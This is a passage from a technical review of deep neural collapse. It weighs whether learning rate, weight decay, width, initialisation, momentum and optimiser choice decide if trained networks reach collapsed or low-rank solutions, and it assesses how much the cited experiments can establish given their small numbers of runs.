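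The theorem also gives little information about low-rank solutions. With squared error, every linear layer at the end of the network must have rank $K$, so the theorem shows that stability favours evenly spread class averages over uneven ones of the same rank. The low-rank alternatives to DNC need either a ReLU later in the network or cross-entropy loss. If the theorem's reasoning carried over to such networks, raising the learning rate would make DNC more common, whereas the noise view suggests it would make DNC less common. Some measured ranks conflict with the prediction that DNC becomes more common.

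### What a stability limit leaves undecided

Stability excludes some minima but doesn't determine which of the others training reaches. At a learning rate of 0.5, the two-weight network can settle at $(1,1)$, at $(1.5, 0.67)$ or at any minimum between them, depending on where it starts. In large networks the stable region contains far more solutions. The central flow describes a path through this region, but computing that path requires the initialisation and the whole loss landscape.

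Lowering the learning rate during training weakens the limit on sharpness further. Dividing a rate of 0.1 by ten twice raises the limit from 20 to 2,000, so the final rate rules out very few minima. The early rate can still affect which minimum SGD reaches by changing the path of training. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the rate during training, sharpness rose again but levelled off below the value it reached in runs that used the lower rate throughout.

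With cross-entropy, the limit may stop applying. For two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Without weight decay, the logits keep growing, so the landscape flattens. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the loss $e^{-x}y^2$, which becomes flatter as $x$ grows. At a learning rate of 2, the sharpness limit is 1. A run that starts at $(0, 0.1)$, where the sharpness is about 2, swings to $y = -0.3$, $0.88$ and $-2.0$, and these swings push $x$ up to 1.46. After the fourth step, the run is at $(3.33, -0.14)$, where the sharpness is about 0.07, and it stays below the limit from then on.

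Tarmoun and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on symmetric, separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin even at large learning rates. In some data geometries, though, a large learning rate amplifies other components of the weights during the unstable phase, and these remain after any finite number of steps. For cross-entropy, the learning rate may therefore affect how close a run gets to its final direction more than it affects the direction itself. Weight decay stops the logits from growing, but if it is weak, the curvature at the minimum can still be well below $2/\eta$.

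Even where the stability limit applies, it favours DNC or a low-rank solution according to which is flatter, and that is a property of the loss landscape.

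## The view that landscape, width and initialisation select the minimum

The learning rate and batch size may matter less than the noise and stability views suggest. Gradient descent mostly moves downhill, so a run usually ends in the basin where it starts. If some solutions have much larger basins than others, most runs will reach them under any reasonable training settings. The outcome then depends on the shape of the landscape, which varies with the network's width and depth, and on the starting point, which the initialisation sets.

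### Training compared with random guessing

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea on a large scale. One can sample from the Bayesian posterior without training by drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that label every training example correctly. A function's share of this sample depends only on how much of weight space produces it. If SGD finds each function about as often as it appears in the sample, the preference for some functions comes mainly from how weights map to functions, and SGD adds little.

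This procedure is infeasible because almost no random network fits the data. Mingard and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities with Gaussian processes, statistical models that describe random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width. For SGD, they counted how often training reached each function. For each comparison, they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks on a two-class task, usually stopped each one as soon as it labelled the training set perfectly, and recorded its labels for a set of test examples. They treated networks with the same test labels as the same function.

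Mingard and colleagues found that, among functions that fit the training data, posterior probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions made few errors on the test set. SGD found each function about as often as its posterior probability predicts. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for datasets including images and film reviews, and for variants of SGD such as Adam. Batch size had a small but measurable effect, which a change in learning rate could offset, so they treat batch size and learning rate as second-order influences.

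This is good evidence about the labels that networks give to new examples, but it applies only loosely to neural collapse. With two classes, DNC is optimal and there is no competing low-rank solution. Most runs ended when the training errors disappeared, whereas collapse develops mainly after that point. A collapsed network and a low-rank one can also give the same label to every test example, and the comparison then counts them as one function. Applying the view to neural collapse requires comparing the solutions as points in weight space.

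### How much room each solution has

Garrod and Keating made this comparison in the deep unconstrained features model with cross-entropy, weight decay and no ReLUs. Under DNC, a single number determines the logits, the margin $\alpha$. For $K$ classes, $L$ layers and $n$ examples per class, the gradient vanishes where

$$\lambda\, n^{\frac{1}{L+1}} = \frac{\alpha^{\frac{L-1}{L+1}}}{K-1+e^{\alpha}}.$$

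With two or more layers, the right-hand side is zero at $\alpha = 0$, rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. If weight decay is weak, two margins satisfy the equation, one tiny and one large. If it is too strong, no margin does, so the model has no DNC solution. Garrod and Keating's main experiments used ten classes, two layers, five examples per class and $\lambda = 2^{-10}$. The larger margin is then about 7.0, and raising $\lambda$ above about 0.05 removes the DNC solutions.

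The solution with the larger margin is the one with no negative curvature, so gradient descent can settle there. This doesn't explain why training would reach DNC more often than competing solutions. Garrod and Keating's explanation is that DNC takes up more of the landscape.

In a chain of matrices, one can rotate the output of one matrix and undo the rotation in the next without changing the logits. Every solution therefore belongs to a continuous family of solutions with the same loss. A solution of rank $r$ uses $r$ perpendicular directions in each layer, and if the layer has width $d$, there are $rd - r(r+1)/2$ independent ways to turn them. For a single direction in three dimensions this gives 2, the latitude and longitude of a point on a globe. Adding up the $L$ layers of features gives

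$$D = L\left(rd - \frac{r(r+1)}{2}\right).$$

With ten classes, DNC has rank $K-1 = 9$ and the paired solution has rank $r = 5$. In a network with two layers of width 70, the DNC family has 1,170 dimensions and the paired family has 670. The ratio is 1.75, and it approaches $(K-1)/r = 1.8$ as the width grows. Each neuron added to both layers increases the difference in dimension by eight.

Garrod and Keating obtain the same limit, but they leave out rotations among directions with equal singular values, which lowers their dimension count for DNC. By their count, DNC has a smaller family than the others in narrow networks and a larger one in wide networks. These rotations change the individual weight matrices, so they belong in the count, and DNC then has the larger family at any width of $K$ or more. At a width of 10, the DNC family has 90 dimensions and the paired family has 70.

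Dimension is only a rough guide to how often training reaches a solution. At a width of 70, both families are surfaces with zero volume in a 9,100-dimensional parameter space, and the dimension of a surface does not determine the size of the basin around it. Garrod and Keating call their explanation heuristic and note that low-rank solutions still occur when DNC has the larger family. In their experiments at this width, one run ended at DNC and another, with identical settings, ended at the paired solution.

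Flatness might also favour DNC, since the stability limit excludes sharp minima. Garrod and Keating compared the Hessians of the DNC and paired solutions as the weight decay $\lambda$ goes to zero. At both solutions the margin grows like $-\log\lambda$ and the curvature shrinks like $-\lambda\log\lambda$. The ratio of the two curvatures therefore tends to a constant, whether measured by the largest eigenvalue, the trace or the Frobenius norm.

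The constant need not be 1, so one solution may be somewhat flatter than the other. But with weak weight decay both are far too flat for the stability limit to matter at the end of training. For $\lambda = 2^{-10}$, the Hessian formulas give a sharpness below 0.03 for DNC and below 0.06 for the paired solution, while the stability limit at Garrod and Keating's learning rate of 0.5 is 4. If stability affects the outcome in this model, it must do so earlier, while the loss is still falling.

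### Wider networks collapse more often

Garrod and Keating ran gradient descent ten times at each width, using the same settings and starting from random weights. DNC was unlikely in narrow networks, but both its likelihood and the average rank rose with width. In solutions with ranks between five and nine, some classes had the equal angles of neural collapse and the rest formed pairs.

Súkeník and colleagues found the same trend in 2024 in a four-layer ReLU model with squared error and ten classes, using five runs at each width. In ten separate runs at width 30, the intermediate layers ended with ranks between five and eight, whereas DNC would give a rank of ten. Wider networks reached DNC more often and therefore ended at a higher loss. Adding neurons cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, so gradient descent was worse at finding the best solution in the wider networks.

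These experiments are too small to measure the probabilities precisely. With five runs, the measured probability can only be a multiple of 20%. With ten runs, an outcome whose true probability is 50% will appear three times or fewer, or seven times or more, in about a third of experiments. The direction of the trend is credible because it appears with two losses and at two depths, but the width at which DNC becomes the usual outcome is uncertain.

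In full image networks, Súkeník and colleagues found the effect of width harder to interpret, because widening the final layers also changes their share of the network's parameters. In 2026, Garrod and colleagues found a clearer trend. They added three fully connected ReLU layers to a ResNet-20, trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay, and varied the width of the added layers from 50 to 200, with five runs at each setting. The effective rank of the average logits generally rose with width on both datasets.

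The dimension count predicts this trend, but it leaves out how a run gets from random weights to one solution or another.

### How depth pulls singular values apart

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, found a way to follow the path in detail with cross-entropy loss. The difficulty is the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, because it normally changes the singular vectors of the logit matrix at every moment of training. They avoid this by starting from logits with a special pattern, which for four classes is

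$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} z_0 & z_1 & z_2 & z_3 \\ z_1 & z_0 & z_3 & z_2 \\ z_2 & z_3 & z_0 & z_1 \\ z_3 & z_2 & z_1 & z_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every column contains the same four numbers in a different order. The softmax therefore divides every column by the same total, and the matrix of probabilities has the same pattern as the logits. The gradient also has this pattern, so it lasts throughout training. All matrices with this pattern share the same singular vectors, which are, up to scaling, the columns of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. The method is therefore called Hadamard initialisation. Only $K-1$ singular values can change, and they determine everything else. The pattern includes both DNC, where $z_1 = z_2 = z_3$, and the paired solution, where the four numbers are proportional to $1, -1, 0, 0$. The method requires the number of classes to be a power of two.

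In the model with a single layer, gradient flow from any such start with positive singular values converges to neural collapse. The same researchers extended the method to $L$ layers in 2026. The singular values $a_i$ of the logits, after rescaling, then obey

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = g_i\, a_i^{\frac{2L}{L+1}}.$$

The factor $g_i$ measures how much the loss would still fall if $a_i$ grew. It is close to 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the network fits the data.

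The exponent $2L/(L+1)$ comes from multiplying $L+1$ matrices. Each contributes an equal factor $w$ to a singular value $a$, so $a = w^{L+1}$. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the product of the others, $w^L$, and a change in that factor changes $a$ by $w^L$ times as much. The rate at which $a$ changes therefore includes the factor $w^{2L} = a^{2L/(L+1)}$.

With one layer the exponent is 1, so small singular values all grow at the same exponential rate and their ratios stay roughly constant. With three layers the exponent is $\frac32$, and larger values grow faster even relative to their size. If two singular values start at 0.02 and 0.01 and $g_i$ stays close to 1, they reach about 0.10 and 0.027 after about 7.8 units of time, so their ratio rises from 2 to 3.7. Garrod and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" effect.

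Since DNC needs $K-1$ equal singular values, the effect makes it unstable early in training. An opposing effect comes from the loss. The larger a singular value already is, the less the loss falls if it grows further, so $g_i$ is smaller for the larger values. Garrod and colleagues proved that the opposing effect wins, and DNC becomes stable, once the sum of the singular values exceeds

$$\frac{L-1}{L+1}\,(K-1).$$

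With one layer this threshold is zero, so DNC is stable throughout. With three layers and 16 classes it is 7.5, or 0.5 for each singular value. Without the rescaling, this is a margin of 8, at which the network gives the right class a probability of 99.5%. The training loss has by then fallen from 2.77 to about 0.005, so DNC is unstable during nearly all of the fall.

For small differences, the equation leads to a simple rule. If all the singular values are close to a common size $c$, the relative differences between them are proportional to

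$$c^{\,q}\,e^{-c}, \qquad q = \frac{L-1}{L+1}.$$

With three layers, the differences grow about 14-fold as $c$ rises from 0.001 to 0.5, and then they shrink. They shrink extremely slowly because the gradient decays exponentially as the margin grows, a slowdown that Garrod and colleagues call lazy dynamics. With 16 classes, the growth phase takes about 100 units of time, but the differences would take trillions of units to fall to 37% of their peak. In practice, the network keeps whatever differences it has when it fits the data.

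Larger differences can grow without end. Suppose that half of the 16 classes' worth of singular values, eight of them, are larger than the other seven, in the pattern of the paired solution. Garrod and colleagues proved that the gap keeps widening if the ratio of larger to smaller values exceeds

$$\left(\frac{K}{K-2}\right)^{\frac{L+1}{L-1}}.$$

For three layers this is 1.31 with 16 classes and only 1.07 with 64. Beyond this ratio the run heads for the paired solution.

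These proofs require Hadamard initialisation. In simulations from small random weights, Garrod and colleagues found that the singular vectors settled first, while the singular values hardly changed. The singular values then separated as they do under Hadamard initialisation.

### Why wide layers start out towards collapse

How far the singular values separate also depends on how unequal they are when they start to grow. In a wide network with random weights they are nearly equal. With one example per class, the logits change at the rate

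$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} A_l\,(Y-P)\,B_l.$$

Here $Y$ holds the labels and $P$ the predicted probabilities. $A_l$ is the product of the weight matrices above position $l$ in the chain, multiplied by its own transpose, and $B_l$ is the corresponding matrix for the weight matrices below position $l$.

At the start, the network gives every class a probability of about $1/K$, so the matrix $Y-P$ has about $1-\frac1K$ on its diagonal and about $-\frac1K$ everywhere else. This is the shape of the DNC logits, and in wide layers $A_l$ and $B_l$ hardly distort it. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.14 for a width of 50 and 0.01 for a width of 10,000. The rows of a wide random matrix are therefore almost perpendicular to each other and similar in length, and so are its columns. This makes $A_l$ and $B_l$ close to multiples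 of the identity matrix, so the logits start to grow in the DNC shape.

Garrod and colleagues checked this with ten classes, three layers and five runs at each width. In wider networks, the first movement of the logits was closer to the DNC shape, and the logits were still closer to it after growing tenfold. The final effective rank was also higher. Width reduces the initial differences between singular values, while depth amplifies those that remain. At a width of 100, either effect can dominate. Two runs with the same settings ended with effective ranks of 8.9, almost the 9 of DNC, and 4.3.

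This account and the dimension count predict the same trend with width, so the width experiments cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the width is fixed and only the size of the starting weights changes. The landscape and the dimensions of the solution families then stay the same, so any change in the outcome must come from the path SGD takes.

### Small and large starting weights

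In a deep stack, smaller starting weights leave more time for the singular values to separate. By the rule for small differences, a three-layer network that starts with singular values near 0.0001 amplifies their differences about 43-fold, while one that starts near 0.1 amplifies them only 1.5-fold. Garrod and colleagues tested this with 16 classes, three layers and ten Hadamard starts at each scale, and found that the final effective rank rose with the initialisation scale. This supports the idea that runs end near where they start, and the dimension count cannot explain it.

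Shallow networks behave differently. In the single-layer unconstrained features model, Mixon and colleagues found in 2020 that smaller starting weights bring training closer to neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) proved a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network that learns from actual inputs. Their theorem doesn't need weight decay, and the network only has to be at least as wide as the number of classes. But the starting weights must be small, and the dot product of any two inputs must be positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they don't.

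Training in their setting has two phases. While the weights are tiny, the neurons turn towards the data but hardly grow, until the features of different classes are perpendicular. The weights then grow, and the features of each class line up along a single direction, although their lengths may differ. Few real datasets meet the condition on the inputs exactly, but Min and colleagues found that simple ones meet it approximately and show the predicted structure.

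So small starting weights help the features of each class to coincide, but in a deep stack they also allow some directions to outgrow the others. Neither result implies that large starting weights reliably lead to DNC. When the starting weights are very large, a network can enter the lazy or kernel regime, in which it fits the data while its weights barely change (a different use of "lazy" from the slowdown at large margins). In the two-weight network, for example, both weights grow tenfold from $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(1,1)$, but a run from $(10, 0)$ ends at about $(10.0005, 0.1)$, so the first weight hardly moves.

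A classifier in this regime would keep most of its random initial features, and nothing makes these coincide within a class. This problem cannot appear in the Hadamard experiments, because all examples of a class start with the same features. In an ordinary network, raising the initialisation scale might therefore prevent a low-rank solution without producing DNC.

### What gradient flow leaves out

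Most theory of the training path describes gradient flow, which has no learning rate or batch size. Changing the learning rate in such an equation only changes how many steps correspond to a unit of time, and the path stays the same. The theorems therefore don't cover what these two settings add. In their 2026 paper, Garrod and colleagues list batch size, learning rate and initialisation scale among the practical factors that may change how their theory applies. Their experiments on image networks used batches of 10,000 to imitate full-batch training. Garrod and Keating's width experiments all used a learning rate of 0.5.

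In theory, the learning rate should have little influence on the early separation of the singular values. The loss of a deep stack is very flat near the start of training, so gradient descent follows gradient flow closely. For example, for the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$ with all three weights at 0.01, the sharpness is about 0.01, while the stability limit at a learning rate of 0.1 is 20. The learning rate could matter later, when the loss falls quickly and the sharpness rises, if a large step carries the weights out of their current basin.

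Batch size could matter even in the early phase. A random batch of 128 images from ten equally common classes contains 12.8 images of each class on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. Some classes therefore contribute more to the gradient than others at each step, which full-batch training on a balanced dataset avoids. These imbalances partly cancel over many steps, but a deep network could amplify what remains. The gradient-flow theorems don't rule this out, since they don't model noise.

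If the landscape and the initial weights mostly determine which minimum training reaches, two full-batch runs from the same initial weights should usually end at the same rank, even at different learning rates. Rank should then vary mostly between runs that start from different random weights.

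## Does the learning rate change the odds of neural collapse?

If the noise view is right, a higher learning rate should make deep neural collapse (DNC) rarer. The stability theorem suggests it should make DNC more common, and on the landscape view it should make little difference. Almost all the direct evidence comes from the 2024 paper by Súkeník and colleagues, and there is less of it than later citations suggest.

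### The experiments of 2024

Súkeník and colleagues varied the width, weight decay, depth and number of classes in their deep unconstrained features model (deep UFM), but they published no learning-rate sweep. The four-layer runs that ended at ranks between five and eight all used a learning rate of 0.5, so there is no other rate to compare them with.

They varied the learning rate in a real network, a ResNet-20 with a four-layer head trained on CIFAR-10. To imitate the model's loss, they penalised the head's weights and the features that enter the head, but not the ResNet's own weights. They plotted the average rank of the class averages against the learning rate, with two runs at each learning rate. They call the effect less clear than that of weight decay but see "a general downward trend" in rank as the learning rate increases.

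With ordinary weight decay on every layer and a five-layer head, they found no clear relation between learning rate and rank. Training diverged when the learning rate was too large, so they could not test the rates where an effect might be easiest to see. The runs they describe in detail used a learning rate of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on MNIST. In the head's third layer, the ranks were eight or nine on CIFAR-10 and five to seven on MNIST.

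None of these experiments measured how often training reaches DNC at different learning rates. Súkeník and colleagues plotted the probability of DNC against width, but for the learning rate they plotted average rank, which doesn't determine that probability. With ten classes, DNC requires rank 10. If two runs at one learning rate end at ranks 10 and 6, and two runs at another both end at rank 8, the average is 8 in both cases, but DNC is possible only at the first learning rate. A learning rate could also lower the average from 8 to 6 without changing the odds of DNC, if those were already zero. Even rank 10 doesn't guarantee DNC, because ten class averages can span ten dimensions without being perpendicular or equal in length.

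The claim has grown stronger with repetition. In their introduction, Súkeník and colleagues list a high learning rate, high weight decay and small width as causes of strong low-rank bias, without mentioning the weaker wording in their appendix. Garrod and Keating then cite them as observing that the learning rate can affect the probability of reaching DNC. Elsewhere in the same paper, Garrod and Keating credit Súkeník and colleagues only with showing that DNC becomes more common with greater width or weaker weight decay, which the experiments support much better.

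Garrod and Keating also cite a 2022 study by Tomer Galanti and colleagues, who observed lower-rank networks at higher learning rates, smaller batch sizes and stronger weight decay. The study's theory gives upper limits on the rank of the weight matrices. Such a limit can distinguish DNC from a low-rank solution only if it is below the number of classes.

No later paper appears to have repeated the learning-rate sweep with more runs or plotted the probability of DNC against the learning rate. The larger experiments published in 2026 measured neural collapse only in the last layer.

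### What a few runs can establish

Five runs per setting can detect only extreme differences in the probability of DNC. Even if all five runs produce DNC, the true probability could be as low as 0.48, because $0.48^5$ is about 0.025, the usual cutoff at each end of a 95% confidence interval. If one learning rate gave DNC in all five runs and another in none, chance alone would produce such a split in about 0.8% of experiments. If the second gave DNC twice, the figure would be about 17%, too high to conclude that the learning rate made a difference.

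To distinguish two probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs at each setting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Separating 0.5 from 0.7 takes about 90 runs per setting, and separating 0.5 from 0.6 takes about 385.

An average over two runs is also a rough measurement of rank. In the deep UFM, runs with identical settings ended at ranks from five to eight, which suggests a standard deviation of about one. The difference between two such averages then also has a standard deviation of about one, so the average ranks at two learning rates would have to differ by about two to stand out from chance. The variation may be smaller in the ResNet-20, where five runs with identical settings all ended at rank five or six. A trend across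 many learning rates is better evidence than any single pair because it uses all the runs, but Súkeník and colleagues did not estimate the size of the trend.

### Weight decay has a clearer effect

Weight decay has been easier to study because its effect is larger. In 2024, Súkeník and colleagues varied it in a four-layer deep UFM with 15 classes, running each value five times. The rank fell as weight decay rose. Gradient descent sometimes reached DNC when weight decay was very small and never when it was very high. The same effect was clear in the ResNet-20 with the four-layer head, over three runs per value, and in the version with ordinary weight decay on MNIST, over four.

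Garrod and Keating measured the probability of DNC in their two-layer model, with ten runs per value. DNC tended to become more common as weight decay fell. This may be partly because weight decay is what penalises rank. As weight decay goes to zero, the best loss that DNC can achieve approaches the lowest possible loss, so a low-rank solution offers less and less advantage.

Súkeník and colleagues needed a high value of ordinary weight decay to get class averages of lower rank on CIFAR-10. Their published run used 0.08, 160 times the 0.0005 common for image networks. A high learning rate was not necessary, since Garrod and Keating found a low-rank solution on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of only 0.001, using cross-entropy, a three-layer head and weight decay of 0.01.

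Because weight decay matters this much, a change in how strongly or how long it acts can look like an effect of the learning rate. In plain SGD, each update multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ before adding the gradient's contribution, so raising the learning rate while keeping $\lambda$ and the number of steps fixed strengthens the decay.

### The product of learning rate and weight decay

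The same product appears in a different role in layers with batch normalisation, which ResNet-20 normally has. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's output to a standard average and spread, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights $w$ by a constant does not change what the network computes. The gradient $g$ is then perpendicular to $w$, and one step of SGD gives

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

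The gradient lengthens the weights and the decay shortens them. The two effects cancel when $\eta^2\|g\|^2 \approx 2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$, so each step turns the weights through an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

Only the direction of the weights matters in such a layer, so doubling the learning rate has the same effect on the speed of learning as doubling weight decay. In the runs with ordinary weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues used $\eta = 0.005$ with $\lambda = 0.08$ on CIFAR-10, and $\eta = 0.01$ with $\lambda = 0.04$ on MNIST. The product $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0004 in both cases, so the weights turn by about 1.6 degrees per step. In a network like this, varying either setting has partly the same effect as varying the other.

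The sweep that did show a downward trend had no weight decay in the ResNet, so the weights in its normalised layers keep growing. Let $G$ be the size of the gradient when the weights have length one, and suppose that it stays constant. The gradient at length $\|w\|$ then has size $G/\|w\|$, and after $t$ steps $\|w\|^2$ is about $\eta G\sqrt{2t}$. The effective learning rate for the direction of the weights, $\eta/\|w\|^2$, is therefore about $1/(G\sqrt{2t})$, which does not depend on $\eta$. On this rough estimate, changing the learning rate has little lasting effect on the normalised layers and acts mainly on the head.

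### Training time

A low-rank solution takes time to form, because weight decay has to shrink the directions that the network no longer needs. A lemma in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024) gives the speed for a chain of matrices that learns a low-rank target. If the unneeded components all start at size $\epsilon$, their size $\rho(t)$ after $t$ steps satisfies

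$$\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(\lambda+\epsilon)\big)^t \;\le\; \rho(t) \;\le\; \epsilon\,(1-\eta\lambda)^t .$$

One of the ResNet-20 experiments uses $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.005$. With these values, shrinking a component by a factor of 1,000 takes at most about 27,600 steps, or 71 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. At a learning rate of 0.005, the upper limit is about 276,000 steps, or 706 epochs. If every run in a sweep lasts the same number of epochs, runs at low learning rates may still have small leftover singular values when training stops, so they would appear to have higher rank although they were approaching the same solution. This could produce the downward trend even if the learning rate has no effect on which minimum training approaches.

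Training time is less likely to matter in the deep UFM itself. Súkeník and colleagues trained a seven-layer model with 15 classes for 200,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 and weight decay of 0.0025, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink a component by a factor of $e^{250}$. Some small singular values still remained in the later layers, and the researchers could not tell whether longer training would remove them.

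Neural collapse also takes longer than fitting the data. In the 2024 theorem of Jacot and colleagues, training first fits the data in a time of order $\log(1/\lambda)$, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The linear layers become balanced over a time of order $1/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.001$, these times are about 7 and 1,000, ignoring constants. At a learning rate of 0.001, a time of 1,000 is a million steps. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) builds on this result to prove that the features of a class can keep drawing together long after the network has fitted the training set, and that the strength of weight decay determines the length of the delay.

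Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, timed the onset of collapse. The main network had five hidden layers and trained on MNIST, first with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with squared error. The optimiser was Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Rupa counted a network as collapsed when the variation within classes fell below 1% of the variation between them. Collapse took an average of 380 epochs with weight decay of 0.00001, 290 with 0.00005 and 297 with 0.0001. With 0.0005, none of three runs collapsed, but so few runs are still compatible with a true probability of collapse of up to 0.71.

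Rupa did not sweep the learning rate. In one comparison, when the same network was trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 instead of Adam at 0.001, its features shrank towards zero without forming the regular pattern of neural collapse. Either the optimiser or the learning rate could be responsible, because both changed. A ResNet-20 trained with SGD at an initial rate of 0.1 did collapse in all three runs on each of three datasets, so a high learning rate does not prevent neural collapse in the last layer.

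### Momentum and the form of weight decay

The largest recent set of experiments is in Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*. They trained two image networks, ResNet-9 and VGG-9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with six optimisers. For each combination they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay values, making 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each. They measured neural collapse in the last layer and did not report the rank of earlier layers. Their main plots against weight decay average over the learning rates, so this study does not isolate the effect of the learning rate either.

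Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous update to the current one. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the updates build up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times their usual size, which is 3.3 times for $\beta = 0.7$ and 10 times for $\beta = 0.9$. Zhao and colleagues compared two SGD runs with these momentum values and the same learning rate and weight decay. The runs reached almost the same training loss, but the one with more momentum was closer to neural collapse. Since raising $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.9 acts roughly like tripling the learning rate, this is indirect evidence that a higher learning rate brings the last layer closer to collapse within a fixed number of epochs.

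Zhao and colleagues introduced a measure called NC0, the size of the sum of the rows of the last weight matrix. Neural collapse requires this sum to be zero. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient can't change the sum, because the predicted probabilities and the label both add up to one, so only weight decay can shrink it. Without momentum, each step multiplies the sum by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. With momentum $\beta$ and the usual form of weight decay, the sum shrinks about $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast.

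The table applies this rule to the three learning rates that Zhao and colleagues used for SGD. It assumes weight decay of 0.0005, 60,000 training images, batches of 128, and 200 epochs with the usual two tenfold drops in the learning rate.

| Initial learning rate | Share of the row sum left, no momentum | Share left, momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 18% |
| 0.0679 | 31% | below 0.001% |

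With the same weight decay and number of epochs, runs range from almost no progress to complete convergence depending on the learning rate. The collapse measures are heading towards zero in all of these runs, so the learning rate changes only how far they get. When Zhao and colleagues trained selected runs for up to 2,000 epochs, the measures generally fell further, but runs with stronger weight decay were still closer to collapse.

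The form of weight decay also matters. Coupled weight decay adds $\lambda W$ to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are the same for plain SGD but not with momentum or with optimisers that rescale the gradient. Momentum doesn't amplify decoupled weight decay, so the "no momentum" column also describes SGD with momentum and decoupled weight decay. In one such run, which followed the settings of Papyan and colleagues, NC0 fell by 68.9%, leaving 31%, the same as in the table's bottom row. With coupled weight decay it fell by more than 99.5%.

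The difference is greater between Adam, which uses coupled weight decay, and AdamW, which uses decoupled weight decay. With AdamW, NC0 grew during training, even with weight decay far stronger than Adam's. Zhao and colleagues explained this with a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. With ten classes, a column of the gradient might be $-0.9$ for the right class and $0.1$ for each of the other nine. These entries sum to zero, but their signs sum to 8, so the optimiser pushes the row sum away from zero at every step until weight decay balances the push. Each entry of the row sum then has size $(K-2)/\lambda$ for $K$ classes, whatever the learning rate.

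With coupled weight decay, the optimiser adds the decay term to the gradient before taking the sign, so the term can reverse the update's direction once the weights are large. Zhao and colleagues proved that NC0 then goes to zero if the learning rate is lowered to zero on a suitable schedule. In an experiment, they kept the total weight decay constant and gradually shifted it from the decoupled to the coupled form. NC0 improved smoothly, as did the measures of how equally the class averages are spread and how well the weights are aligned.

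The theorem about signs assumes the features have already collapsed and covers training of only the last layer, not the whole network. The experiments are stronger evidence that optimisers differ. In some AdamW runs, features nearly coincided within each class and the class averages were well spread, but the weights were not aligned with those averages. An optimiser can produce some parts of neural collapse without others, so how often collapse occurs depends on which measure an experimenter uses.

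Pan and Cao (2026), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, proved a lower bound on how collapsed the last layer must be in networks close to the lowest possible loss. The bound depends only on weight decay, the training loss and whether the last layer has batch normalisation, so the learning rate can affect it only through the loss that training reaches.

### Runs that diverge

Comparing learning rates is also difficult because more runs fail to train well at some rates than at others. Zhao and colleagues kept only runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy, about 2,500 of the 3,888. For ResNet-9 on FashionMNIST, they ran 216 combinations at each of two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.01. Their analysis of how NC0 relates to weight alignment includes 170 runs at the lower rate and 114 at the higher one. The excluded runs probably had strong weight decay or high momentum, in which case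 the remaining runs at the two rates differ in more than the learning rate.

Súkeník and colleagues could test only a limited range of learning rates because training diverged at large ones. The lack of a clear relation between learning rate and the odds of neural collapse under ordinary weight decay is therefore weak evidence about rates near the stability limit.

A better experiment would need a moderate amount of computing. Each run in the study by Zhao and colleagues took 8 to 16 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, testing six learning rates with 90 runs each would take 72 to 144 hours, although runs at low learning rates would need to be longer.

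### Can higher learning rates lower the rank and still favour collapse?

The 2024 sweep links high learning rates to lower rank, while Jacot and colleagues' theorem uses stability at a large learning rate to guarantee neural collapse. These results concern different parts of a network and different measures, so they do not necessarily contradict each other, although they appear to.

| | Experiments of Súkeník and colleagues | Theorem of Jacot and colleagues |
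|---|---|---|
| Final layers | Four or five layers with ReLUs between them | Several layers with no ReLU between them |
| Possible rank of the class averages | Can be far below the number of classes $K$ before the last ReLU | Must be $K$, because the outputs have rank $K$ |
| Measure | Number of singular values that are not close to zero | Ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value |
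| Meaning of a large learning rate | Large compared with the other rates in the sweep | Large enough for the stability limit to restrict the sharpness |
| Weight decay | 0.005 in the head, or 0.04 and 0.08 in every layer | Small enough for the network nearly to fit its targets |

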